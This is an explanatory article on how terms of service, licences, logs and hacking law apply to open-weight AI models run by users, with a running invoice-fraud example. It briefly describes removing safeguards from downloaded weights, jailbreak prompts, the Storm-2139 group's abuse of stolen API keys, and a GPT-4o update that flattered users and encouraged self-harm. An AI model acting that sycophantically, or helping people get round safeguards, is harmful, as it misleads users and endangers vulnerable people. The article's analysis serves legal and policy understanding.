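# How laws that rely on terms of service, logs and user accounts apply to self-run open-weight AI models

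## What changes legally when a model runs on the user's own machine?

Most people use AI through a company's app or website, such as ChatGPT, and the company's servers compute the answers. The company also decides what users may do, keeps records of what they did and closes the accounts of people who break its rules. Many of the rules against AI misuse rely on that company. But some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download and run on a home computer. When someone does that, no company handles the requests. Fraud committed with such a model is still fraud, but there may be no contract that forbids it, no record of the model's part in it and no account that identifies the user.

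### Weights, licences and terms of service

The downloadable file contains the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. The weights and ordinary software to run them make up a working model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if a licence restricts its use. People often call these models "open source", but most developers withhold the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

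A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and users reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. A self-run model is an open-weight model running on hardware the user controls.

When a model runs on the user's own machine, its use is governed by a model licence instead of a hosting company's terms of service. Terms of service are a contract between the hosting company and its users. A model licence is the permission, with any conditions, under which a developer releases weights for download. Either may come with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes how much licences differ. Meta lets people download its Llama models but forbids a list of uses, and it requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate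 licence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model for commercial use and any kind of modification.

Permissive licences like DeepSeek's are more common than restrictive ones. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, as of January 2026. They found that 61.4% had a permissive licence and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The second figure leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up nearly a fifth of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen but doesn't mention it in the licence or in the documentation beside the download, so a person could download the files in good faith without learning of the policy. Lawyers also doubt whether a developer can enforce such a policy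 against someone who merely downloaded a file.

### What a hosting company supplies

Police, regulators and courts rely on a hosting company's terms to determine what is forbidden, its logs to determine what happened, and its accounts to identify who did it.

The company's terms forbid certain uses and make the user responsible for them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as of 6 November 2025. All six made the user solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and no provider accepted liability for what its model produced. Pandit and colleagues think this is unfair to consumers, because an output depends on the company's model as well as on the request, and the user cannot inspect or control the model. That is a good objection when a model unexpectedly produces something unlawful,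 but a much weaker one when a fraudster asked for the deceptive text. Someone who downloads R1 instead of using DeepSeek's chat service never has to accept the service's terms.

Logs are the company's records of prompts, outputs, times, network addresses and payments. OpenAI's privacy policy, as captured in March 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, covers the user's network address, browser type and settings, and the date and time of each request. Conversations stay in a ChatGPT account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI's systems erase them 30 days later, according to Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*. Even a hosted conversation can therefore disappear if nobody asks for it in time, though a court can override the deletion schedule. In litigation involving the New York Times, OpenAI had to keep consumer chats indefinitely, an obligation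 that ended in September 2025.

An account connects the log to a person. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to register with accurate and complete information, forbid them to share their login, and make them responsible for everything that happens under the account. Paying customers must also supply full billing details. These requirements don't prove identity, because a dishonest user can register under a false name, and breaching the contract is unlikely to worry someone who is planning a crime. The payment method and network address are often better leads for identifying the user.

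With this information, the company can refuse a request, suspend the user and report the matter. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for threats of violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. If they find a serious enough breach, OpenAI revokes access, may ban the person's other accounts and tries to stop them opening new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists milder measures, such as warnings and limits on sharing content, and a right of appeal. Other companies reserve similar powers. All six sets of terms that Pandit and colleagues read allowed suspension and termination, and all six mentioned automated filtering or detection.

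*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy and may not know it exists.

Sokhansanj (2025) argues in *Local AI Governance* that governments have written AI rules on the unspoken assumption that identifiable organisations run the models and control access, monitoring and content. A model on a laptop needs no data centre or constant internet connection, so a regulator has nothing to inspect. If somebody outside the European Union adapts a regulated model and people then run the new version locally, he writes, EU regulators would probably never see it. China's internet filtering has a similar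 gap, because a model has to be downloaded or carried in on a disk only once. He adds that terms of use are also hard to enforce, since companies usually do so by cutting off the customer, which they can't do when the model runs on the customer's own machine.

Sokhansanj concludes from this that top-down regulation generally fails for local AI. He proposes voluntary labelling of AI-made content, optional safety software that users configure themselves, oversight by open-source communities and legal protection for developers who act responsibly. His argument is stronger against rules that regulate services than against rules that regulate people. A ban on fraud applies with or without a hosting company, although a host's records may make the fraudster much easier to find. He concedes that there is little direct evidence about misuse of local models, and that he extrapolates much of his case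 from research on hosted ones.

### Between the hosted service and the home computer

Hosted and self-run use are two ends of a range. A developer that keeps its weights private can decide who offers the model. Once it publishes them, other companies can run the model and sell access to it, and individuals can run it on their own machines or rented ones. The table compares how four arrangements usually work, though companies' practices differ.

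| Arrangement | Who sees the prompts | Who can identify the user | Who can stop the use | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer, from account, payment and network records | The developer | The developer's terms of service |
| Third-party host | The host, but not ordinarily the developer | The host, from the same kinds of record | The host | The host's terms of service, with the model licence behind them |
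| Rented cloud server | The user; the cloud company does not ordinarily look | The cloud company, from customer and payment records | The cloud company, by shutting off the server | The cloud company's terms for the server, and the model licence |
| Personal computer | The user | No host; investigators need other evidence | No company; police can seize the machine | The model licence, if it has any conditions |

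A third-party host charges users to run the model for them. It receives each prompt and sends back the result, so it could in principle do everything the developer does on its own service, but it chooses whether to do so. Nobel and colleagues describe the software around a deployed model, which checks users' permissions, filters inputs and outputs, and logs the exchanges. Two services with identical weights can behave very differently because one company has built more of this software than the other.

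A cloud company that rents out computing time may know that a customer hired a powerful machine for six hours and paid by card, but it normally has no reason to know whether the customer used it to draft letters or analyse rainfall. Sokhansanj points out that running open models in data centres usually takes significant investment and a physical presence, which makes oversight easier. A model's size therefore affects how visible its use is. The full version of R1 needs several servers, so most people who want it are likely to use the arrangements in the middle rows of the table, although compressed versions run on expensive consumer machines.

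Owning the computer does not make a model self-run. Someone who opens ChatGPT on their own laptop is still in the top row, because OpenAI's servers run the model and the laptop only displays the output.

### One fraud, four sets of records

Suppose a fraudster has a model draft a batch of emails to the accounts staff of a medium-sized company. In each one, the fraudster poses as the finance director and asks the recipient to pay a supplier's invoice into a new bank account.

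A fraudster who drafts a scam on the developer's own service breaks the contract. OpenAI forbids any illegal, harmful or abusive activity, and most rivals have a specific rule against fraud. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares five providers and marks a ban on fraud and similar abuse at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It leaves the box for DeepSeek empty, but its discussion says all five have some wording on fraud, deception or scams, and all five forbid illegal activity. The developer holds the registration details, any billing details, and the network addresses and times. It also holds the prompts and drafts, unless the fraudster has deleted them and the 30 days have run out. The model may refuse to help, and if it doesn't, the company may flag the conversation and close the account.

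The provider may also notice nothing, because a polite request to pay an invoice reads much the same whether or not it is honest, and a careful fraudster will not explain the plan to the model. The provider is even less likely to report the user to the police, at least under OpenAI's published test, which concerns imminent harm and appears in a statement about violence. The logs would probably matter later, after a victim complained and investigators asked for them.

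If the fraudster uses a third-party host, that company can hold much the same records as the developer would, though it may keep fewer. An investigator who asks the model's developer will learn nothing about the user and has to find out which host served the request. The host can refuse requests, filter content, suspend accounts and report misuse if it has built the systems to do so.

When a fraudster runs the model on a rented cloud server, the cloud company ordinarily doesn't see the drafts. It has a customer name, a payment record, the hours the server ran and perhaps the IP addresses from which someone connected. The prompts may survive on the rented disk if the fraudster's software saved them and nobody has erased them. The company can shut off the server and close the account, but it will seldom have a reason to until somebody complains, and it cannot refuse an individual request that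 it never sees.

When the model runs on a personal computer, no outside company records the drafting or has an account it can suspend. The model may still refuse to write the email, since developers train many open-weight models to turn down harmful requests, but nobody else will see the refusal or follow it up. The licence may forbid fraud or allow every use. Files on the machine may show what happened, but only to someone who has found it and has the legal power to search it. The emails in the victims' inboxes and the bank transfer exist in all four cases, because the fraud produces them however the model is run.

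### Safeguards and recall

A self-run user can also easily get around the model's own refusals, because anyone who holds the weights can alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Separate filters offer even less protection, since the user can leave them switched off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the danger from them lies mainly with well-resourced groups. That limit offers little protection in the fraud example, because writing a convincing email does not require the largest model.

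A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

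Hugging Face and similar sites can delete their own copies of a model, which deters casual users. But Sokhansanj recounts that when Hugging Face removed a model trained on posts from a hateful forum, people could still download it elsewhere.

### Why people run models themselves

Most reasons for running a model locally are unrelated to evading rules, and confidentiality is the clearest. Sokhansanj cites researchers who used local models to remove patients' identities from radiology reports. He also mentions lawyers, who worry that a hosting company's logs could expose a client's secrets or even cause the client to lose legal privilege. These users choose a local model because it leaves no log with a hosting company.

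*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines discussions between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models locally. Members wanted privacy, freedom to experiment and independence from suppliers. One complained that unannounced changes to a hosted model had broken their work. Another calculated that a large batch of text cost $20 in electricity to process at home, compared with $400 through the cheapest hosted service. Running models at home did not always save money, however, and a different member estimated that new hardware would take six years of constant use to pay for itself. Some members wanted models without content filters, for uses such as horror stories and erotic role-play. Many found the software hard to set up and the hosted models more capable.

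Researchers may also need to run models themselves because hosted services do not provide direct access to the weights. Tse and colleagues note that some work on how models reach their answers requires that access.

A clinic that uses a local model to anonymise scans and a fraudster who uses one to draft invoices look the same to outsiders, because neither sends prompts to anyone. Sokhansanj argues that the authorities would have to monitor personal computers to tell such users apart, which he considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

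## Can a developer enforce its use restrictions against someone who downloaded the weights?

A developer usually can't enforce its use restrictions against someone who downloaded the weights, at least in the United States, although no court seems to have decided the matter. Its case is strongest against someone who clicked "I agree" on its official download page and then broke the terms, and much weaker against someone who got the same file elsewhere. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Henderson and Stanford law professor Lemley examine the possible claims and conclude that most of these restrictions have a weak legal basis.

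Suppose the invoice fraudster drafts the emails on a home computer, using a model whose licence forbids fraud, and the developer wants to enforce that licence.

### The copyright claim

An ordinary software licence is enforceable through copyright. Copying a protected program without permission is infringement, and the licence gives permission. If the user breaks a condition of that permission, the permission no longer applies and the owner can sue for infringement. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over open-source software for model railways. The licence required anyone who redistributed the software to keep the credits, and the court treated that requirement as an enforceable condition of the copyright licence. The owner doesn't have to prove that the user agreed to anything, because copyright binds everyone.

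The same claim works for a model only if somebody owns a copyright in the weights, and Henderson and Lemley think usually nobody does. US copyright protects works by human authors, and the Copyright Office said in 2023 that a person must have had creative control over the work. It compared a prompt to an AI system to instructions given to a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training, because engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of weights. They add that the copyright statute excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and that weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

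There is a reasonable argument that copyright protects model weights. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though no human wrote those digits individually. Someone who downloads a model also copies the whole file, whereas many defendants who won software cases had copied only a functional part of a program. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from source code that a programmer wrote, and that weights have no such original. That seems right about the individual numbers, but a developer could still argue that its choices of data and training goals shaped the whole, as an editor's choices shape an anthology. Chae and colleagues, writing in 2026, also think protection is unlikely but say there is no settled precedent.

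Developers could try to claim something other than the weights, but the alternatives aren't promising:

- **The training data.** US law protects a collection of material only if someone selected or arranged it creatively, and it has no general database right. Developers scrape most of their data from the internet and filter it automatically.
- **Text stored inside the model.** A developer could train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, and then claim that every copy of the model contains a copy of that text. But authors who are suing AI companies already argue that models contain copies of their books, so a developer would be helping its opponents.
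- **The software that runs the model.** Copyright probably does protect this, but users can run the same weights with other software.

Even if copyright protected the weights, it might not help a developer enforce a ban on fraud. Courts distinguish conditions of a copyright licence from other promises in it, which the owner can enforce only under contract law. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a rule against using bots to play World of Warcraft. The court required a connection between the broken rule and one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and found none. A rule against writing fraudulent emails looks much more like the bot rule than like the requirement to give credit in *Jacobsen*.

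### The contract claim

Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, and a contract requires agreement. US courts generally enforce terms when a user had to click to accept them, and generally refuse when the terms were only linked somewhere on the site. Pages that say "by signing in you accept our terms" fall in between. Whether the user read the terms rarely matters. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to all 86 generative AI tools they sampled, and they cite earlier research in which only 0.2% of internet users opened the terms.

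Some downloads meet this standard. Meta makes people click to accept its licence before they download Llama from the official repository, and Stability AI does the same for its Stable Diffusion image models. If the fraudster got the model this way, the developer could at least argue that the fraudster accepted the licence and then broke it.

Use restrictions are harder to enforce when the developer uses a standard open-source licence. Chae and colleagues examine Apache 2.0, the most common licence among the 500 popular models they studied. It grants broad rights to use and modify the work, does not require the user to accept anything, and lists all the conditions for passing the work on. If the developer also posts a list of forbidden uses on its website, the list contradicts the licence, and Chae and colleagues think the licence will often prevail. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models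 under Apache 2.0, so it faces this problem in addition to the lack of notice.

A contract binds only the people who made it, so a developer's terms don't bind someone who never dealt with it. Suppose a hobbyist agrees to Meta's terms, downloads Llama and uploads a copy elsewhere without the terms. A fraudster who downloads that copy has promised Meta nothing. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Meta might have a claim against the hobbyist for dropping the terms, but the hobbyist didn't commit the fraud and may have no money.

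Courts have sometimes let restrictions follow a copy of a program from one owner to the next. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for AI models, because the restriction must attach to some property. If Meta held a valid copyright in the weights, the re-upload would matter much less, because the fraudster would need Meta's permission to copy them from any source.

The developer would also have trouble recovering damages, because a court normally awards a contract claimant what the breach cost it. The company that paid the false invoice loses a great deal, but the developer loses little or nothing, particularly if it gave the model away. The developer could claim that the fraud hurt its reputation, but it would struggle to prove that one batch of emails did so, or to quantify the harm. It could instead ask for a court order telling the fraudster to stop, but it would still have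 to find the fraudster and couldn't see whether the fraudster had obeyed.

### Copyright preemption

Even a valid contract can be unenforceable because of copyright preemption, the US doctrine that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that imitate or conflict with it. Congress chose to leave facts, ideas and methods free for anyone to copy. If a company could forbid that copying just by posting terms, it could give itself a kind of copyright that Congress had refused to create.

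The Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to a copyright owner's exclusive rights. Most courts therefore ask whether a state-law claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement. They disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as that element.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because copyright restricts everybody while a contract restricts only the people who made it. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, with terms in the package that prohibited commercial use. Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The court enforced the terms even on the assumption that copyright did not protect the listings. Many courts have followed this decision, and under it copyright law would almost never override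 a model licence that the user had agreed to.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of drawing visitors away by copying the transcriptions and showing them in search results. Genius couldn't sue for infringement because it didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court held that copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction of the material, which is a right that copyright law governs.

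*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) was decided on conflict preemption, which applies when enforcing a state-law claim would obstruct the aims of the federal statute. Bright Data had collected public posts from X (formerly Twitter) and sold the data. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, but X tried to use its terms to stop others from copying them. Judge Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, ruled that X could not do this. He found that X's users had never given it the right to exclude others. X's terms would also have prevented people from relying on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and would have taken material such as usernames and "likes" out of the public domain. He stressed that X had imposed the same terms on hundreds of millions of people, unlike a contract negotiated between two companies.

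A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Henderson and Lemley think they could adopt it, even if they follow *ProCD*, because the judges in *ProCD* never discussed conflict preemption.

Most courts hold that copyright law can preempt a contract claim over a work that has no copyright protection, as long as the work is of a general kind that copyright covers. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and two neighbouring states, departed from this view in a 2004 case about ideas, and Henderson and Lemley consider that decision a mistake. They know of no court that has decided the point for material produced by a machine. If the majority view applies to weights, a developer could have no copyright claim because the weights are unprotected, and copyright law could still preempt its contract claim.

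### Bans on competition and bans on harmful use

Preemption is a greater risk for some terms than for others. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited people from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban in Llama 3.1 but required developers who built on the model to begin the new model's name with "Llama". Terms like these control copying and adaptation, so they closely resemble copyright. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on training rival models is nearly the same as the claim that failed in *Genius*. It also looks bad for an AI company to scrape other people's work, defend the practice as fair use and then forbid others to use its model to train theirs.

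"Responsible use" terms, which ban things like fraud, impersonation and malicious code, have a better chance of being enforced. A ban on impersonation protects a person's privacy and identity, and a ban on malicious code protects public safety. A court could enforce either without giving the developer control over who copies the model. Henderson and Lemley compare this with a case in which the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers in an advertising campaign, named them, and sold shirts like the ones they were wearing. The Ninth Circuit let the surfers' claim go ahead and later explained that Abercrombie had done much more than republish a photograph.

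This argument fits the invoice fraud well, because the developer objects to the deception and would be happy for people to copy the model for other purposes. But that also weakens the developer's copyright claim, since under *MDY* the broken term must be connected to copying. The developer can therefore probably enforce a ban on fraud only as a contract, which doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it.

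The ban may not be enforceable as a contract either. Under Judge Alsup's approach, a court might object to any company writing its own rules for material it doesn't own. Henderson and Lemley expect judges to be more sympathetic when a term prevents real harm to others, and they note that Alsup would have left state privacy laws in force. They think narrow, specific bans that have little to do with copying are the most likely to be upheld.

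All of this is American law. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law. A developer suing abroad under a foreign contract might avoid the US preemption doctrine, but it would still have to prove agreement and loss.

### Suspending an account

A hosting company can avoid most of these questions by closing the user's account, which doesn't require a copyright, a judge or proof of damage. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer that had used its technology to build a bot imitating US presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political committee that supported him. If the developer had built the bot on downloaded weights, the company that released them would have had to sue to enforce its restrictions.

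A hosting company can also change the rules for its existing customers. Most of the terms Newman and Sawicki studied let the provider amend them at any time. Meta can write stricter terms for the next version of Llama, but people who already have an older version accepted the older terms, if they accepted any.

A developer that notices misuse on its own service can act within minutes and at little cost, but a lawsuit over downloaded weights would be slow and expensive and could easily fail. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anti-hacking or anti-circumvention law would give the developer a better claim.

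### What developers have tried

Meta tried to use copyright to control its first LLaMA model soon after releasing it in February 2023. It had offered the weights only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to unofficial repositories that hosted the model. The sender of such a notice alleges infringement, and websites often remove the material rather than risk liability. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up because the copies kept spreading and some of the people it accused contested the notices. No court ruled on whether Meta had a copyright to enforce.

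The best-known alleged breach of Llama's terms involved the Chinese military. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its acceptable use policy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the episode as an example of how little a licence can do to prevent misuse. It is an extreme example, because an American company would have great difficulty enforcing a US judgment against the Chinese military under any licence. But it does show that breaches are hard to detect, since this use became known through the researchers' own published papers.

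Legal threats can work against people who are easy to find. Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a small open-source project that works with locally run models, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*. The full legal claims aren't public, and AI Productivity only infers that they concern Llama's licence. The project then removed its modified versions of Llama from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic Has Been Served a Legal Notice by Meta Inc*. Both sources are minor websites, so their details should be treated with some caution. A small project may well give in because it can't afford a lawsuit, even one it would have won.

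Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms by 2025, and no such suit over an open-weight model appears to have drawn public attention since. Developers had good opportunities to sue, because the licences for open image models such as Stable Diffusion almost always prohibit making intimate images of people without their consent, and many people have used the models to make them. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued website operators over such images in 2024, relying on California's unfair-competition law.

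Cost can't be the whole explanation, since some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies have a reason not to want a clear victory. Many websites now have terms that forbid AI companies from training on their content. A ruling that made online terms easier to enforce would help those websites too, and AI companies could lose a lot of training data.

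Companies do sue over use restrictions when a business deal goes wrong. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* describes a case in which the legal research company Fastcase accuses Alexi of using a licensed database to build a competing AI product. Alexi has denied wrongdoing. Unlike the developer in the invoice example, Fastcase knows who received its data and what they agreed to, and it can point to a competitor that allegedly profited at its expense.

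### How licence terms get lost

A use restriction can only bind or influence people who find out about it, and many probably never do. One person might retrain a model, another might merge it with a second model, and a third might build an application around the result. Someone has to pass the terms on at each step.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often this happens. They collected records of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, took the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes", and looked for them in software on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They found working uses in about 136,000 projects. They then sorted the licences into categories and checked whether each project had kept its model's category of licence.

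| Licence on the model | Share of linked projects with the same kind of licence |
|---|---|
| Permissive, such as MIT or Apache 2.0 | 91.9% |
| Copyleft, which requires modified versions to stay open | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike, a milder form of copyleft | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning licence, often with use restrictions | 0.4% |

They found that 35.5% of the links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the project had a permissive one. Much of this is probably due to carelessness, because the projects' developers could have fixed 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence.

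The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads machine-learning licences. Jewitt and colleagues interpret them as generally requiring an application to include the model's original terms. When they applied the European Union's licence-checking rules, which do not cover these licences well, the rate fell to 3.2%. Some of the conflicts may also be harmless. If a project contains only code that fetches a model from Hugging Face, a permissive licence on the code doesn't necessarily apply to the weights. Still, a person who reads only the project's licence will think that anything is allowed.

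A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked whether the licence documents were there at all. It traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. Of the 4,077 models it examined with permissive labels, 95.8% lacked the full text of the licence. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Even when a model had both, only 121 of 2,104 linked applications (5.75%) kept its copyright notice.

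The difference between models and applications may come from the websites that host them. GitHub projects usually include a separate licence file, while Hugging Face users usually choose a licence label on the model's description page. Large organisations did no better than individuals. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, seven had both documents.

This audit covered permissive licences, so it did not measure how often use restrictions disappear. It does suggest that they often would, since even a short copyright notice rarely survives. Jewitt and colleagues worry mainly about users, who may be infringing copyright without knowing it if they fail to meet the licence's conditions. That risk is much smaller if Henderson and Lemley are right that weights have no copyright, because users then never needed permission to copy them. Either way, missing documents make it harder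 for the developer to show that a user knew about the terms, let alone agreed to them.

### The case for behavioural-use licences

Some developers write use restrictions into the licence. The best-known licences of this kind, Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), allow people to use, modify and share a model but forbid specific uses. The BigScience project released its language model BLOOM under one, and early versions of Stable Diffusion came with another, which prohibited uses such as giving medical advice. Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% of the 500 most-downloaded models had a custom licence with use restrictions, a category that includes RAILs and Llama's licence.

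The best argument for these licences is that many users want to obey the rules. A hospital or a bank has customers, insurers and lawyers, and it doesn't want to be the test case. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide from August 2026, calls the licence the first legal issue for many companies considering an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation. It advises them to confirm that the licence allows their planned use and to check the licensing history of any model obtained through an intermediary. This shows only what lawyers recommend, but companies that pay for such advice probably follow much of it.

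Henderson and Lemley accept that unenforceable terms can still influence people. A company may give in to avoid a long lawsuit, and they cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that a court would not enforce. Private terms can also cover conduct that the US government cannot ban. The First Amendment protects some hate speech and disinformation, for example, but a developer can still ask people not to use its model to produce them.

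Use restrictions have the most influence on the people least likely to misuse a model. A careful researcher may abandon a useful project because of a licence that a fraudster will ignore. The policy for Llama 3.2 forbids people to remove or get around the model's safety measures and has no exception for good-faith research, but researchers sometimes have to do this to find out how easily the safeguards fail. A ban on medical advice could also stop a clinic from using a model that would help its patients.

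Chae and colleagues want to keep use restrictions but standardise them, build them into licences designed for open-weight models and explain them in the documentation beside the download. This would remove the contradiction with licences like Apache 2.0 and make it harder for users to claim they didn't know the rules. But it wouldn't create a copyright in the weights or bind someone who downloaded a copy without the terms.

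Henderson and Lemley prefer that legislatures prohibit harmful uses directly, because a statute applies to everyone and voters have some say in it. They therefore warn lawmakers not to rely on developers' licences. California did rely on them when it made a licence clause mandatory in its AI Transparency Act.

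## Does hacking law apply when a user alters a model on their own computer?

Hacking law probably doesn't apply if the developer published the weights. US hacking law protects computers from people who have no permission to use them, and a related part of copyright law protects works that the owner keeps behind a technical lock. Someone who retrains a downloaded model to stop it refusing requests is using their own machine to change a file that the developer gave away. A hosting company has a better chance of using these laws, because anyone who misuses its model has to go through its computers.

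### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It is a criminal statute, but a company can also sue under it if an intrusion cost it at least $5,000 within a year. The Act prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" and exceeding authorized access, as when someone allowed to use one part of a system gets into another part that is closed to them. It applies to "protected computers", which in practice include almost any machine connected to the internet.

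For years, many courts treated a breach of a website's terms as exceeding authorized access. Henderson and Lemley describe how companies used this reading to turn contract disputes into hacking claims. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, which broke his department's rules. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and his improper purpose did not change that.

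A hosting company therefore can't win a CFAA claim just by proving that a customer broke its terms of service. If the invoice fraudster drafts the emails through an ordinary paid account, the fraudster has broken the contract but hasn't hacked the host. The Court left open whether a limit on access has to be technical or can also be written in a contract. That could matter if a host's terms close off part of its system, but a ban on fraud restricts what customers may use the system for, not which parts they may access. The law is less clear about a banned customer who returns under a new account.

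### Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act

The second statute is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The U.S. Copyright Office summarises its basic rule as a ban on circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes decrypting, bypassing, removing or deactivating the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if it ordinarily requires people to supply something, such as a password, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Section 1201 also prohibits supplying tools made mainly for circumvention.

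The U.S. Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and in the 2024 round researchers asked for one that would let them study bias and harmful output in AI systems. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) therefore considered whether a model's safeguards count as access controls. It examined filters that check requests and answers, hidden instructions that a host adds to each request, and training that teaches a model to refuse. It concluded that none of them effectively controls access to a work, because a user doesn't have to supply anything like a key and an almost endless variety of prompts will get through.

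The Office also considered "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get answers that a model would normally refuse to give. It said these do "not seem to qualify" as circumvention, since it saw no evidence that a system processes them differently from other prompts. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on exemptions, agreed about most of the research but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a host's hidden instructions would be circumvention. Courts don't have to follow either agency, but Henderson and Lemley read the statute much as the Copyright Office does.

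### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has used both statutes against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes creators who built the tools, providers who adapted them and sold access, and users who generated images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented.

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that people were using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images. An API key is a long string of characters that works like a password for software. These keys gave access to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for using OpenAI's models. Microsoft alleges that the group stole them from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to make thousands of harmful images.

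Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. The judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company considered essential to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft argued that the case belonged in Virginia partly because the group had used .org and .net addresses, and the companies that manage those addresses are based there.

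The hosting company's account records were not enough to identify the culprits, because the keys belonged to the victims. According to Microsoft's slides about the case, the seizure produced further evidence. When the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group began guessing one another's identities in online channels that Microsoft was watching. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other people. By the end of February, Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

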